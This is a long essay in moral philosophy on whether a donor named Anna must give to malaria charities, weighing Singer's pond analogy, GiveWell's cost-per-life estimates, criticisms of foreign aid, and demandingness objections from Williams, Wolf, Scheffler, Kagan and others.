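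The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection to Murphy's view. Suppose you and another person could together save someone's life for $20, but the other person refuses to pay his $10. On Murphy's view, you have no duty to pay the full $20, even if the person dies for lack of the other $10. That is very hard to believe. It is also hard to believe that if two children are drowning in a pond, and you save one while the other bystander walks off, you have no duty to save the second child because you have done your half.

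Still, the complaint about unfairness is a good one, though it seems to be a complaint against the people who do nothing. Some philosophers therefore hold that the duty to do your share differs in kind from the duty to make up for others. On this view, when others refuse to help, you have to do their share out of humanity, and they owe something to you as well as to the victim. Anna then has less of an excuse than Murphy gives her. But if the duty to make up for others is weaker than the duty to do her own share, a smaller sacrifice might be enough to release her from it.

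### Injustice as the cause

Suppose a bully pushed the child into the pond, instead of the child slipping in. The bully ought to go in after the child, but if he won't, you must. Very few people would say you could leave the child there because someone else was at fault. The same is true of poverty. If Anna blames a corrupt government for the lack of malaria control, she has good reason to be angry with it, but the children need the nets just as much.

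But if you pushed the child into the water yourself, you have a reason to help that no bystander has, and you might have to accept a much greater loss. People make this distinction when they think about trade. In *Confronting Consumers' Complicity*, Flade, Messer and Imhoff reanalysed five exploratory studies with 1,460 participants in total and ran two preregistered experiments with 778 and 528 participants. They compared people who had bought goods made in sweatshops with bystanders who hadn't. When participants judged other people in the abstract, they thought the buyers had a moderately stronger obligation to support the workers.

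Some people seem to think that much weaker kinds of involvement create duties. In the same Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander discusses the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", the idea that you become responsible for a problem once you "touch" it. He thinks this describes our reactions fairly well but would be a terrible rule to live by. He imagines that you own a cabin by a river that carries a drowning child past it every hour. For $525, a man with a truck will move the cabin to a place where you can't hear the children, and nobody will blame you any more. A distant acquaintance needs the same $525 to cure a rare disease. If contact with a problem is what makes you responsible, you can avoid doing wrong by paying the man with the truck, even though this helps nobody.

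He then adds a neighbour who lives out of earshot. The river carries the children past your house, and you pull out one a day. You offer to pay 80% of the cost of a lifeguard if the neighbour pays the other 20%. The neighbour refuses, and calls you a monster for saving so few children. Alexander thinks you are obviously the better person, and he is right. A believer in contact could reply that the neighbour has a worse character but has broken no duty, since the river doesn't run past his house. This is consistent, but it means people can avoid most duties to the poor by living in a rich suburb.

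### Help that spreads thinly

In the pond case, your help goes to one child who would otherwise certainly die, while nets slightly reduce the risk of death for each of many children. Nobody can say afterwards which child would have died without Anna's money, and perhaps none would have.

Suppose that 1,000 people have each drunk from a different bottle and that exactly one bottle contained poison. For $5,500 you can give all of them the antidote. You can be sure that you will save someone, but nobody will ever find out whom. Now suppose instead that you know who drank the poison, and the antidote for that one person costs $5,500. You save one life for the same price in both cases, and it is difficult to see why the duty should be weaker when you don't know whose life it is.

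One of the 1,000 people is going to die, and that person will lose as much as the person you could have identified. This is true even though each of them faces only a one in a thousand risk, which someone might consider too small for anyone to ask much of you to remove it.

Now suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that all 1,000 bottles contain poison, and otherwise none do. On average, the antidote still saves one life, but 999 times out of 1,000 you will have spent $5,500 and saved nobody. Many people are much less sure that you must pay in this case. Pummer denies that being unable to tell in advance whom we will save, or having some tiny chance of failure, weakens our reasons to help. But he makes an exception for Risky Diffusion, a case in which we can't say that our help will probably save lives.

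Whether this exception covers Anna depends on how much she gives. Suppose that $5,500 averts one death on average, and that each child's fate is independent of the others'. A gift of $5,500 then has a 63% chance of averting at least one death. If she gives the whole $24,000, the chance rises to about 99%, but if she gives $750, the chance that year is only about 13%. So the exception might seem to excuse people who give a little but not people who give a lot, which would be odd.

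It probably excuses neither. If Anna gave $750 every year for thirty years, she would have about a 98% chance of averting at least one death. A thousand people who each gave $750 in one year would avert well over a hundred deaths. If each of them had kept the money because one gift probably saves nobody, those deaths would have happened. Anyone who invokes Risky Diffusion also has to explain why we should look at one donor in one year rather than at the donor's whole lifetime or at everyone who gives.

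### Combinations of features, and biased intuitions

No single feature tested so far establishes that Anna may keep her money, but a combination might. Kagan pointed out in 1988 that a feature may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another, because its effect depends on what else is true. Seeing the child, being the only possible helper and knowing who will live might each make no difference alone but matter together. People who think there is a separate and stronger duty of rescue can say that this happens at the pond. Those who defend a strong duty to give deny that the features matter even in combination.

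The surgeon case doesn't settle this, because it removes only distance. The surgeon can still see the student, knows who is in danger and is the only one who can help. Suppose we remove these features too, so that the student is somewhere behind a wall, a thousand others could press the same button but won't, and pressing it costs $5,500 and has a 63% chance of saving at least one person in a large crowd. Most people will feel less sure of the duty well before all these changes are made, and they may not be able to say which one made the difference.

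A supporter of Singer will say that this loss of confidence is a bias. Experiments can help to show this by finding which features people's judgments respond to, but they can't show whether those features ought to matter. If people judged Anna more harshly because of the order in which they read the questions, everyone would agree that something had gone wrong, because nobody thinks that order is morally relevant. But people would surely also say that she owes more to her brother than to a stranger, and only someone who already thinks that family ties shouldn't count would call that a bias.

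Kamm argues from our considered judgments about cases, so she loses part of her evidence if experiments find that distance doesn't affect people's judgments when everything else is held equal. She could reply that careful reflection on well-designed cases is a better guide than people's reactions in a psychology experiment. That may be true, but fewer people would agree with her than she seemed to assume.

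An intuition about nearness may also have a good basis even if nearness isn't important in itself. Astral Codex Ten borrows John Rawls's idea of people who agree on rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. They would agree to contribute to a common fund for anyone in desperate need. They would also want a rule for emergencies the fund can't reach in time, and the obvious one is that whoever is closest should act. Police forces do the same when they send the nearest officer to a crime. On this account, the person nearest the pond has a special job, but the child in the pond matters no more than a child in Burkina Faso.

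This explains why nearness seems so important without dismissing the intuition. It also does little to excuse someone who rescues people nearby and gives nothing, because the same agreement would require contributions to the fund. Alexander doesn't say that Anna must contribute. Since no such fund exists and most people aren't paying, he thinks it is virtuous but not obligatory to give as if they were. But this excuses her because other people aren't doing their part, the same reason that seemed so weak when the other person refused to pay his $10.

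## Estimating what a gift does far away and near home

Singer's argument depends on donations preventing deaths, and every calculation about Anna so far has assumed a cost of $5,500 per death prevented. Researchers can't directly observe a mosquito net preventing a death, so they calculate this figure from several other estimates, some much more certain than others.

### From a dose of medicine to a life saved

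GiveWell's clearest example is seasonal malaria prevention. Where most malaria comes in one season, health workers go door to door giving young children a monthly course of preventive drugs. GiveWell (2024) explains what a $3,000 gift to Malaria Consortium, a charity that supports these campaigns, would achieve in Nigeria.

Delivering a monthly course costs about $1.37, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses. Children get an average of 4.4 courses a season, so the money protects 498 children. Without the drugs, malaria would kill about 4.1 children a year among these children and the older children around them, who also benefit because there is less malaria to catch. About 70% of these deaths, or 2.9, would come in the season when the drugs give protection, and the campaign prevents 46% of those, or 1.3 deaths.

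If GiveWell's donors pay for these children, other funders will probably move some of their own money to other programmes. GiveWell subtracts this effect too, and estimates that $3,000 saves one life.

The medicine costs about $6 per child, but saving a life costs $3,000 because nearly all of the 498 children would have survived anyway. The same is true of nets. According to GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025*, a $13 million grant would pay for about 3.6 million nets and avert about 2,800 child deaths, or one for every 1,300 nets.

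The newest averages are in GiveWell's guide to its estimates (GiveWell 2021), last updated in November 2025. Besides the $5,500 per life saved for nets, they include $4,500 for payments to parents who have their babies vaccinated, $4,000 for malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements.

GiveWell advises against choosing a charity by the lowest average cost per life saved, because the average doesn't show what the next dollar will do. Vitamin A's lower average is therefore not enough reason for Anna to switch from nets. In GiveWell's example, a charity can save a life for $5,000 in the areas with the most malaria and for $8,000 in areas with less. Once it has covered the worst areas, a new donor pays $8,000 to save a life. Anna's choice may also make less difference than she thinks, because if she gives to the vitamin A programme, GiveWell may send less of its own money there and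 more to nets.

### How far to trust the figure

Charities have often advertised much lower costs. Nothing But Nets told donors that $100 would save ten lives, which would be true only if every child who received a $10 net would otherwise have died. Experts have made large mistakes too. GiveWell (2017) reports finding errors that made one estimate in a standard reference work on global health wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell now publishes its own calculations, but it warns that many of the inputs are extremely rough.

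The number of children who would die without help is one of the weakest figures in the estimate. Countries with a lot of malaria keep poor records of causes of death, so GiveWell relies on a global statistical model and assumes that for every death malaria causes directly, it contributes to 0.75 deaths from other causes. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) describes this assumption as a highly uncertain best guess. Without it, the estimated number of deaths would be 43% lower. GiveWell's best guess for Burkina Faso is that 0.67% of unprotected young children die of malaria and associated causes each year, but its staff think the rate could easily be as low as 0.31%. If it were, the preventive medicine would do less than half as much good per dollar.

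The medicine may also be less effective outside trials. Trials found that it reduced malaria cases by 75%, while a large study of real campaigns found reductions of only about 25% to 55%. GiveWell trusts the trials more but can't explain the difference. It also worries about theft and poor monitoring of nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where some may never reach a household.

GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) raises a different problem. These campaigns return to the same children every year, so if a frail child might have died in any of three seasons, three donors could each take credit for saving the same life.

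The cost also varies by place. GiveWell estimated it at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. Given all this, Anna might reasonably treat $5,500 as the middle of a range from about $3,000 to $11,000. At $11,000 per life, $6,000 would avert about half a death on average.

### What $6,000 buys near home

Rich countries also put prices on health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health or a longer time in worse health. For many years NICE usually accepted treatments that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, and in December 2025 the British government agreed to raise this range to £25,000 to £35,000. Anna's $6,000 is about £4,500, which would buy seven to nine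 weeks of full health for one person at the new range.

NICE's threshold is the most the health service will normally pay, so ordinary care should be cheaper. In 2015 the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service gained a year of full health for about every extra £13,000 it spent. At that price, £4,500 buys about four months.

Published costs for Anna's shelter would be the best comparison, but the Family Options Study, run for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, gives some idea. It followed more than 2,000 homeless families in the early 2010s. Emergency shelter cost about $4,800 a month per family, while short-term help with rent cost about $880. A night shelter for single adults that relies on volunteers probably costs less than the family shelters did, but prices have also risen since then.

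| Use of $6,000 | Published cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $5,500 per death averted | About 1.1 deaths averted |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 per death averted | About 1.5 deaths averted |
| Treatment at NICE's threshold | £25,000 to £35,000 per year of full health | Seven to nine weeks of full health |
| Emergency shelter for a family | About $4,800 a month | About five weeks |
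| Short-term rent help for a family | About $880 a month | Nearly seven months |

If each child the nets save gains only fifty years of life, Anna's $6,000 buys about 55 years, more than 150 times what the English health service would get for the money even on Claxton's figure.

The gap is large mainly because rich countries have already paid for the cheap ways of saving lives. Their children have vaccines, clean water and doctors, and few are at risk from malaria. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* cites World Bank figures showing that 40.8 of every 1,000 children in low- and middle-income countries die before they turn five, compared with 5.1 in high-income countries. Most of the treatments an English hospital could add with an extra £4,500 are expensive and extend the life of someone already ill by a few months. Higher wages and rents also widen the gap, since most of the cost of a shelter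 is staff and a building.

The comparison is a little unfair because it sets some of the best charities in the world against ordinary services at home. Rent help kept a family housed for less than a fifth of what emergency shelter cost, so Anna could do several times as much good locally by choosing carefully, but that would still leave most of the 150-fold gap.

Her brother's rehabilitation compares much better with the nets. In its malaria analysis, GiveWell counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as one unit of good, and averting the death of a child under five as 116. If rehabilitation doubled Anna's brother's consumption for thirty years, it would produce 30 units, compared with about 127 from spending the same $6,000 on nets. Even on this optimistic assumption, the nets do about four times as much good, though that is far below the earlier factor of 150.

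Neither sort of estimate covers everything. NICE counts health, so it gives no credit for a warm room, a volunteer who remembers your name, or a town where people don't have to sleep in doorways. A cost per bed doesn't measure what the shelter does for Anna and the other volunteers, or what the town would lose if it closed. GiveWell's figures also leave out a great deal, including the grief that parents are spared and most of the suffering from malaria that doesn't kill. The shelter's unmeasured benefits have counterparts in Borno, where families have neighbours and volunteers too. Anna's time is different from her money, because she can't spend Tuesday night handing out nets in Nigeria, so her shifts take very little from the children there.

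### Government aid cuts and private gifts

GiveWell's averages come from grants it made before governments cut aid sharply. In March 2025 the United States said it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its aid agency. Britain announced it would reduce aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that compiles official aid statistics, projected in June 2025 that total aid would fall by 9% to 17% that year.

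In The Lancet in 2025, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues used data from 133 countries to estimate that USAID's work had prevented about 92 million deaths over two decades. They projected that the cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (with a range of roughly 8 to 20 million), including about 4.5 million among children under five. The projection assumes that the past relationship between American spending and death rates will hold, that the cuts will last, and that nobody will fill the gap. Some funders have filled part of it, so 14 million is probably too high, but even a small fraction of that would be a catastrophe.

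A cut on this scale could make Anna's gift more valuable. GiveWell lowers its estimates for malaria medicine by 7% to 51%, depending on the place, because other funders might have paid for it. If those funders no longer have the money, most of that reduction disappears. In the Nigerian example, $3,000 would save 1.3 lives instead of one. Where GiveWell made its largest reduction, the value of a gift would roughly double.

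There are two reasons to expect less than this. First, private donors rely on clinics, data and health workers that government aid helped to pay for, and a net campaign is harder to run without them. Second, other private money is arriving. GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in its 2025 reporting year in direct response to the cuts. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announces that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures will provide $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. Reid acknowledges that each further dollar will achieve less as a result, since GiveWell funds the best opportunities first.

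Anna might wonder whether anyone still needs her $6,000. Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding more good opportunities than it can fund. The Against Malaria Foundation, which would buy Anna's nets, says in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that it could use another $4 to $5 billion over six years. The charity has an interest in saying so, but malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015, so the need is real. The cuts and the new money have opposite effects on the estimate, and $5,500 remains a reasonable guess for now.

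### Whether aid harms the people it is meant to help

All these estimates treat harm as a small correction, but the philosopher Leif Wenar thinks donors should take it much more seriously. His "Poverty Is No Pond" (2011) argues that giving to aid is quite unlike rescuing a drowning child. The rescuer can see that the child is safe and that nobody else got hurt, while a donor acts through a long chain of charities, contractors and officials in a country she may know nothing about. Aid can strengthen corrupt officials or draw skilled people away from other work, and the organisations that report on the results often depend on keeping donors happy.

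Wenar returned to the subject in Wired in 2024, after a court sentenced the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried had been a leading funder of effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. Wenar describes asking a table of aid workers which charity saves the most lives. "None of them," one answered, and the others laughed. They went on to talk about corrupt officials, clueless bosses, and their hope that their projects did more good than harm.

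This evidence about those workers' projects is worrying, but we can infer little from it about mosquito nets, which researchers have tested in many trials. GiveWell also counts some harms. For example, it takes 4% off its estimate for malaria medicine because the drugs may breed resistance, though it admits it hasn't reviewed the data since 2020.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied to Wenar on his blog. Schliesser (2024) reports in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* that Pettigrew divides the criticism into two claims: that the charities GiveWell recommends do some harm as well as good, and that nobody can be sure of the balance in advance. Both can be true of something well worth doing. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs with side effects and sometimes withdraw a drug when better evidence comes in. Pettigrew adds that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty,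 so encouraging people to give locally would "entrench inequality and abandon those with the greatest need".

Schliesser thinks this misses part of Wenar's case. Some of the harm is predictable, because aid reliably benefits the people who make careers in it and distorts local politics to the disadvantage of the poorest. He also points out that South Korea became rich within a generation with little help from foreign charity. Better laws, trade and institutions may do more for the poor over time than donations. Even so, he is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm and sees no reason to criticise people who give to it.

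The philosopher Larry Temkin, who had supported aid charities for decades, develops the political worry in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). He draws on the economist Angus Deaton, who argues that governments become answerable to their citizens partly because they need tax revenue. If foreigners pay for the clinics, a government can neglect its people's health and keep power anyway. The aid then improves care in the short term but leaves citizens with a worse state for decades.

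Temkin recognizes that one donor's gift is too small to have this effect. He worries that each gift might do good by itself while all of them together do harm. Anna can't simply reply that $6,000 won't corrupt the Nigerian government, because anyone who adds up the benefits of many small gifts has to add up the harms as well.

The development economist Justin Sandefur asks in *The life (only) you can save* (2024), a proposal to GiveWell, why governments haven't already spent the money if a few thousand dollars can save a child. They may be too poor, or they may have other priorities, perhaps partly because they expect foreigners to pay. After the American cuts, Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the health budget, which suggests that Temkin and Deaton are describing a real effect. But the sum was well short of what the United States had been providing, and children would die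 while the government decided what to do about the rest.

Research on whole countries gives Temkin less support. The economists Sam Jones and Finn Tarp (2016) tested whether aid damages political institutions and found a small positive effect overall. Studies like this have trouble separating cause from effect, since donors may favour countries that are already improving. The study also covers all aid, while Temkin's worry is strongest for aid that replaces basic services. Malaria Consortium's campaigns fit his description only partly, because each country's national malaria programme leads them and the charity provides money, drugs and training.

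### What the doubts do to Anna's decision

Doubts about how much good a gift does have little effect on the comparison with spending at home. Even if GiveWell has overestimated the benefit of nets by a factor of ten, Anna's $6,000 would still buy more than fifteen times as much healthy life through nets as through the English health service. But the nets would no longer do more good than her brother's rehabilitation if the rehabilitation worked as well as the optimistic example assumed.

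Doubts about whether a gift does more harm than good are more serious. If Anna thought there was a one in ten chance that her gift did as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected value would fall by a fifth. If she put the chance at one in four, the value would halve, and averting a death would in effect cost her $11,000. A one in ten chance of harm would cancel the expected benefit only if the harm were nine times as large as the good.

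Temkin might answer that it could be, because a bad government ruins far more lives than a net campaign saves. This is possible, but the gift could also have large hidden benefits. Parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them and keep them in school longer, and healthier citizens may demand more of their government. Without better evidence about which effects are larger, it seems reasonable to discount the value of Anna's gift by about half, but hard to justify discounting it to nothing.

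Anyone still convinced that nets do harm has to decide what to do with the money instead. Anna could pay for research into malaria vaccines, which doesn't relieve any government of its duties. She could send cash directly to poor families, which GiveWell thinks does between a twenty-eighth and a tenth as much good as malaria medicine. Or she could support campaigns to change the rules of trade. Wenar has long argued that rich countries shouldn't buy oil and minerals from whoever has seized them by force, but this approach has risks too. The philosopher Chris Armstrong, commenting on Schliesser's essay, complains that Wenar ignores the research on economic sanctions, which often hurt the poorest people in the country they target.

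So the criticisms mostly change where Anna should give. They would excuse her from giving only if they applied to every good use of her money, and neither Wenar nor Temkin believes that. They do weaken the demand where the sacrifice is large. If she halves her estimate, giving the $12,500 meant for her pension averts about one death instead of two, which makes it somewhat easier to argue that she may keep it. Giving the $5,500 meant for clothes, meals and a phone she doesn't need would then avert about half a death, and it is hard to see how those purchases could be worth more than that.

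## Weighing the cost to yourself on a single occasion

Halving GiveWell's estimate makes it easier for Anna to defend keeping her pension, but she still needs a reason to keep money that would prevent a death. The usual reason is that giving it up would be too great a sacrifice. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why a loss should count for more in her decision when she is the one who bears it, and how much more.

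### Projects, saints and do-gooders

Bernard Williams gave an influential early statement of the demandingness objection. He asked how people could see a project they have built their lives around as one satisfaction among many, which they must drop whenever other people's projects change the total. In a passage that Samuel Scheffler (1994) quotes in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Williams calls this demand "an attack on his integrity". By integrity he means acting from your own convictions.

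Suppose Anna has helped at the shelter for ten years and made most of her friends there. Her employer now offers her overtime on the nights she volunteers, and the pay would buy enough mosquito nets to do more good than her shifts. A utilitarian would tell her to take the overtime and donate the pay. Her disappointment would count, but only as much as anybody else's.

Scheffler thinks part of Williams's complaint would count against every moral view except egoism, since all the others hold that people must sometimes abandon their projects. If a flood had trapped families in the next street, Anna would have to leave the shelter and help them. Scheffler therefore directs the complaint at a belief only consequentialists hold, that Anna may give her projects time and energy only in strict proportion to their value for the world as a whole. People don't come to care about things in proportion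 to that value.

The objection doesn't depend on grand projects either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a moral view can seem too demanding merely because it forbids you to relax.

In *Moral Saints*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) describes a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. She is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. The saint might be a Loving Saint, who is happy only in making others happy, or a Rational Saint, who would enjoy ordinary pleasures but gives them up out of duty. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, notes that Wolf expects the two to seem much the same in public. Wolf objects to both because a saint's moral virtues leave so little room for other good qualities. Anna, for example, would have no time to learn the cello if she became a saint.

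Adams (1984) replied in *Saints* that actual saints are rarely dull and have joys that nobody else can know. In *Strangers Drowning* (2015), the New Yorker writer Larissa MacFarquhar describes some modern candidates for sainthood, including Dorothy Granada, an American nurse who ran a women's clinic in Nicaragua; Baba Amte, who founded a community for people with leprosy in India; and a couple who adopted twenty children.

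These people are better evidence for Adams than for Wolf. Amte's work was the project of his life, and two parents with twenty adopted children clearly have attachments. But they chose causes that suited them, whereas Anna might be miserable in such a life and wants to know whether she may refuse it. Their families also bore some of the burden, since each new child had to share the parents' attention with all the others.

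Wolf's argument doesn't settle Anna's question, because morality can require an unattractive life. In *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, Koltonski reads Wolf as allowing that morality may be extremely demanding but holding that it is still rational to live your own life.

### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler wanted a moral permission to refuse. He rejected the idea of a protected zone, under which Anna would have to do as much good as possible half the time and could do whatever she liked the other half. He objected that this would divide her into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist could be as cruel as she pleased.

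He proposed instead that people may give their own interests extra weight in every decision. Let C be what helping would cost Anna, B what others would gain, and M the multiplier. She must help only if

B > M × C

and may decline if B is no more than M times C. The rule uses impartial measures of B and C, so a broken leg is the same size whoever's leg it is. If M is 1, Anna is back with consequentialism, and as M rises she gets closer to egoism. But she may always help even when she doesn't have to, so the rule leaves room for supererogatory acts. Scheffler calls this permission an agent-centred prerogative. He admits that the mathematical precision is artificial, but thinks that almost anyone who is neither an egoist nor a consequentialist needs some rough weighting of this kind.

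To apply the rule, Anna can reuse GiveWell's scale, which assigns one unit to doubling a person's consumption for a year and 116 to averting a young child's death. Because of the doubts about aid, she assumes that averting a death costs $11,000.

If she gives up the clothes, the meals and the phone, her spending this year falls from $41,500 to $36,000, a loss of about 0.2 units if equal percentage changes in spending matter equally. If the $12,500 in her pension would grow enough to provide $1,250 of a $24,000 annual retirement income for twenty years, she would lose about 1.5 units by giving it up. Her brother would lose 30 units, on the same optimistic assumption about rehabilitation as before, but his loss belongs in the calculation only if she may count it as her own.

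| What Anna would give up | Cost (C) | Gain from nets (B) | B ÷ C | If M = 10 | If M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, meals and phone ($5,500) | 0.2 | 58 | About 280 | Must give | Must give |
| Pension saving ($12,500) | 1.5 | 132 | About 85 | Must give | May keep |
| Brother's rehabilitation ($6,000) | 30 | 63 | About 2 | May pay for it | May pay for it |

Even with a multiplier of 100, Anna would have to give $5,500, and she might also have to give some of the $36,000 she lives on. If she cut that by $6,000, she would lose less than 0.3 units of consumption, or less than 30 after applying the multiplier, while the nets would do 63 units of good. She could refuse only if the cut hurt her more than twice as much as the lost spending suggests, perhaps because she had to leave her home. The poorest people gain so much more from such sums than Anna loses that only a very large multiplier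 can offset the difference.

### A rising multiplier or an absolute limit

Using the same value of M for every case gives odd results. If M is 10, Anna may refuse to die to save ten strangers but must die to save eleven. If M is 100, she may let a hundred strangers each have a headache to avoid having one herself, which seems petty.

Some philosophers therefore let M rise with how much you would lose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, you may refuse to put up with a headache only if others would gain less than five times what you would lose. If you would lose your legs or your life, M might be twenty or thirty. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* also rejects Scheffler's fixed proportion and sketches an alternative prerogative.

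This gives better answers about headaches and deaths, but the pension is a problem. To keep the $12,500, Anna needs an M of at least 85. Losing her life would be far worse, so if M rises with the size of the loss, it must be higher still when her life is at stake. She could then let more than 85 strangers die to save herself. Many people will accept that. But those who would set M at around twenty or thirty when her life is at stake have to conclude that she must give up the pension.

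Another view is that nobody has to accept certain losses, however many people would benefit. Scheffler raises this possibility but leaves it open, and the encyclopedia gives the example of being tortured to death to save many lives. An absolute limit would explain why the soldier who throws himself on the grenade is a hero rather than someone doing his duty, however many people are nearby.

The difficulty with an absolute limit is that what morality requires changes abruptly at the limit. Suppose losing both legs is beyond it and losing one is not. Anna might then have to lose one leg to save fifty people, but could refuse to lose both to save a million. A multiplier that rises steeply but stays finite avoids this jump, though with enough lives at stake it would require her to accept the torture. No gift Anna could make on a single occasion comes near these losses, although a lifetime of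 giving might.

### Why heroism is optional

The multiplier determines when Anna may refuse, but it doesn't explain how a sacrifice can be the better act and still be optional. Theron Pummer answers this in *The Rules of Rescue* by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A requiring reason counts towards an act being obligatory. The fact that a stranger will otherwise die is a requiring reason to help. A permitting reason, such as cost to yourself, can make it permissible not to do what the requiring reasons favour, but it can't make anything obligatory.

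If you can save a stranger without losing anything, you must, because nothing opposes the requiring reason to do so. If you would lose your legs in the rescue, that loss releases you from the requirement, but you may still go ahead, and doing so would be heroic. Daniel Muñoz's review of the book compares this with a rescue that would crush the legs of an unwilling third person. The harm to that person is a requiring reason against the rescue, so the rescue is wrong. If the loss of your own legs counted in the same way, the heroic rescue would be wrong too.

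The same problem arises when the stakes are small. Suppose Anna can either give ten units of good to a stranger or keep nine for herself, and her own interests give her a requiring reason with ten times the usual weight. Her own reason is much stronger, so it would be wrong of her to help the stranger, which few people believe. She would also have a free choice only when the two reasons were exactly equal. If she could keep one unit for herself, she could choose either option when others would get ten, but she would have to help if they would get eleven and refuse if they would get nine.

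The British philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this by denying that the two reasons have precise relative strengths, which leaves a range of cases where either choice is permitted. But it seems strange that Anna's freedom to refuse should depend on such an obscure fact about reasons. Other philosophers weigh the requiring reasons once to find out what Anna has most reason to do, and again to find out what morality permits. Douglas Portmore's version of this approach implies that giving your life for two strangers is irrational, though morality permits it.

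Kagan had already pointed out the general difficulty in 1984. If reasons of self-interest can't be compared with reasons to help others, it is hard to see why Anna must ever help, even when she would lose almost nothing. If they can be compared, she must act on the stronger one. He doubted that any account could avoid both problems, but permitting reasons do seem to. They have weight, so muddy clothes can't outweigh a child's life, but they can only release her from a requirement.

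Muñoz thinks Pummer's idea is essentially right but incomplete. He asks why harm to yourself should remove the requirement to save someone while leaving the rescue just as good.

### The search for a justification

Scheffler tried to explain the source of the permission. Each of us has a point of view from which our own projects matter out of proportion to their value for the world. He argued that a moral view can reasonably reflect this fact by not requiring us always to do what is best overall.

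Kagan accepts that we are naturally concerned for ourselves but denies that this justifies Scheffler's permission to favor ourselves. He agrees that giving up a cherished project can be especially painful and that we should count this pain when we weigh the results, but consequentialists can count it too. The fact that people rarely act for the greatest good is no reason to say that they needn't. If it were, they wouldn't have to do anything they were unlikely to do. Scheffler also permits only a limited amount of self-preference, and Kagan sees nothing in our natural self-concern that would set that limit.

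Kagan suggests two ways to fill the gap. Perhaps a requirement isn't genuine if people could never be moved to follow it. Or perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable and can't survive unless people may sometimes favour them. He isn't sure that either suggestion can be made to work.

Another approach starts from the idea that our bodies, time and possessions belong to us. The philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that they would hardly be ours if we had to give them up whenever someone else would gain slightly more. In *What We Owe to Ourselves*, Muñoz (2019) develops a related idea with the example of a spare kidney. A surgeon may not take your kidney without consent, even if a stranger needs it more, because it is yours. Muñoz argues that you hold the same right against yourself. You can waive it and donate without doing wrong, or appeal to it to justify keeping the kidney.

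This explains why donating is optional without supposing you matter more than the stranger, and it is the most convincing of these justifications. But it supports Anna's claim to her money less well. Most people think a government may tax her income but may not take her kidney, so her right to the money is presumably weaker. Ownership also can't always justify a refusal, since she must use her own phone to call an ambulance for the man on the pavement. Muñoz says we may use what is ours as we like only "within reasonable limits". We still need to know how great a need must be before it overrides her right, and the answer will look a lot like a multiplier.

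### Whether the permission would allow harm

Kagan also argues that Scheffler's prerogative would permit murder. Most people think Anna needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if only the sizes of her loss and other people's losses matter, she may also kill her rich uncle to inherit $10,000. M is the extra weight she may give her own interests, and changing it doesn't help, because any M large enough to let her keep the money is also large enough to permit the killing.

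Scheffler replies that a person loses little or nothing by not killing for money, because the money would come with fear, guilt and the risk of prison. Someone who gives away $10,000 she already has suffers a real loss. He adds that a world where people routinely killed for gain would be much worse than one where they merely failed to give.

This works for ordinary people but not for a murderer who feels no guilt and won't get caught. Scheffler replies that killing might still not be good for such a person. That may be true, but the uncle's right to live shouldn't depend on whether killing him would be good for his niece.

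Most people who accept the permission therefore add a separate prohibition on harming. They must then explain to Kagan why a cost to Anna can release her from saving someone but not from the duty not to kill. One possibility is that the cost counts against both duties, but the duty not to kill is so strong that the cost almost never outweighs it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, you may intentionally kill one innocent person only to save at least a hundred others, or ninety if you are one of them.

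Muñoz's account of rights gives a simpler answer. Anna may keep her money because it belongs to her, whereas her uncle's life does not. The account also explains why she may refuse to give a kidney but may not steal one.

### Whose losses count

Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, asks why the objection counts only one person's losses. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die without one of his. Many people feel that a moral view requiring Joe to donate demands too much of him. But a view that lets him refuse leaves Sally to die, and she loses far more than he would. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, applies this to wealth, arguing that supposedly moderate views impose much greater losses on the worst-off than consequentialism imposes on the rich.

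Sobel concludes that people who make the objection already believe that the sacrifices a moral view requires matter more than the harms it lets others suffer. Consequentialists reject that belief, so the objection gives them no new reason to change their minds. Sobel also considers the complaint that consequentialists never let us take time off. He replies that Sally gets no weekends off from kidney failure. The same is true of families who live with malaria.

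The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the usual definition of demandingness, which leaves out Sally's loss. But the definition doesn't explain why Joe's loss should matter more than hers. McElwee argues in *Demandingness objections in ethics* that the objection concerns what a theory requires, not how it ranks actions. Someone can therefore agree that it would be better for Joe to donate, and that Sally has more at stake, but deny that he acts wrongly if he keeps his kidney.

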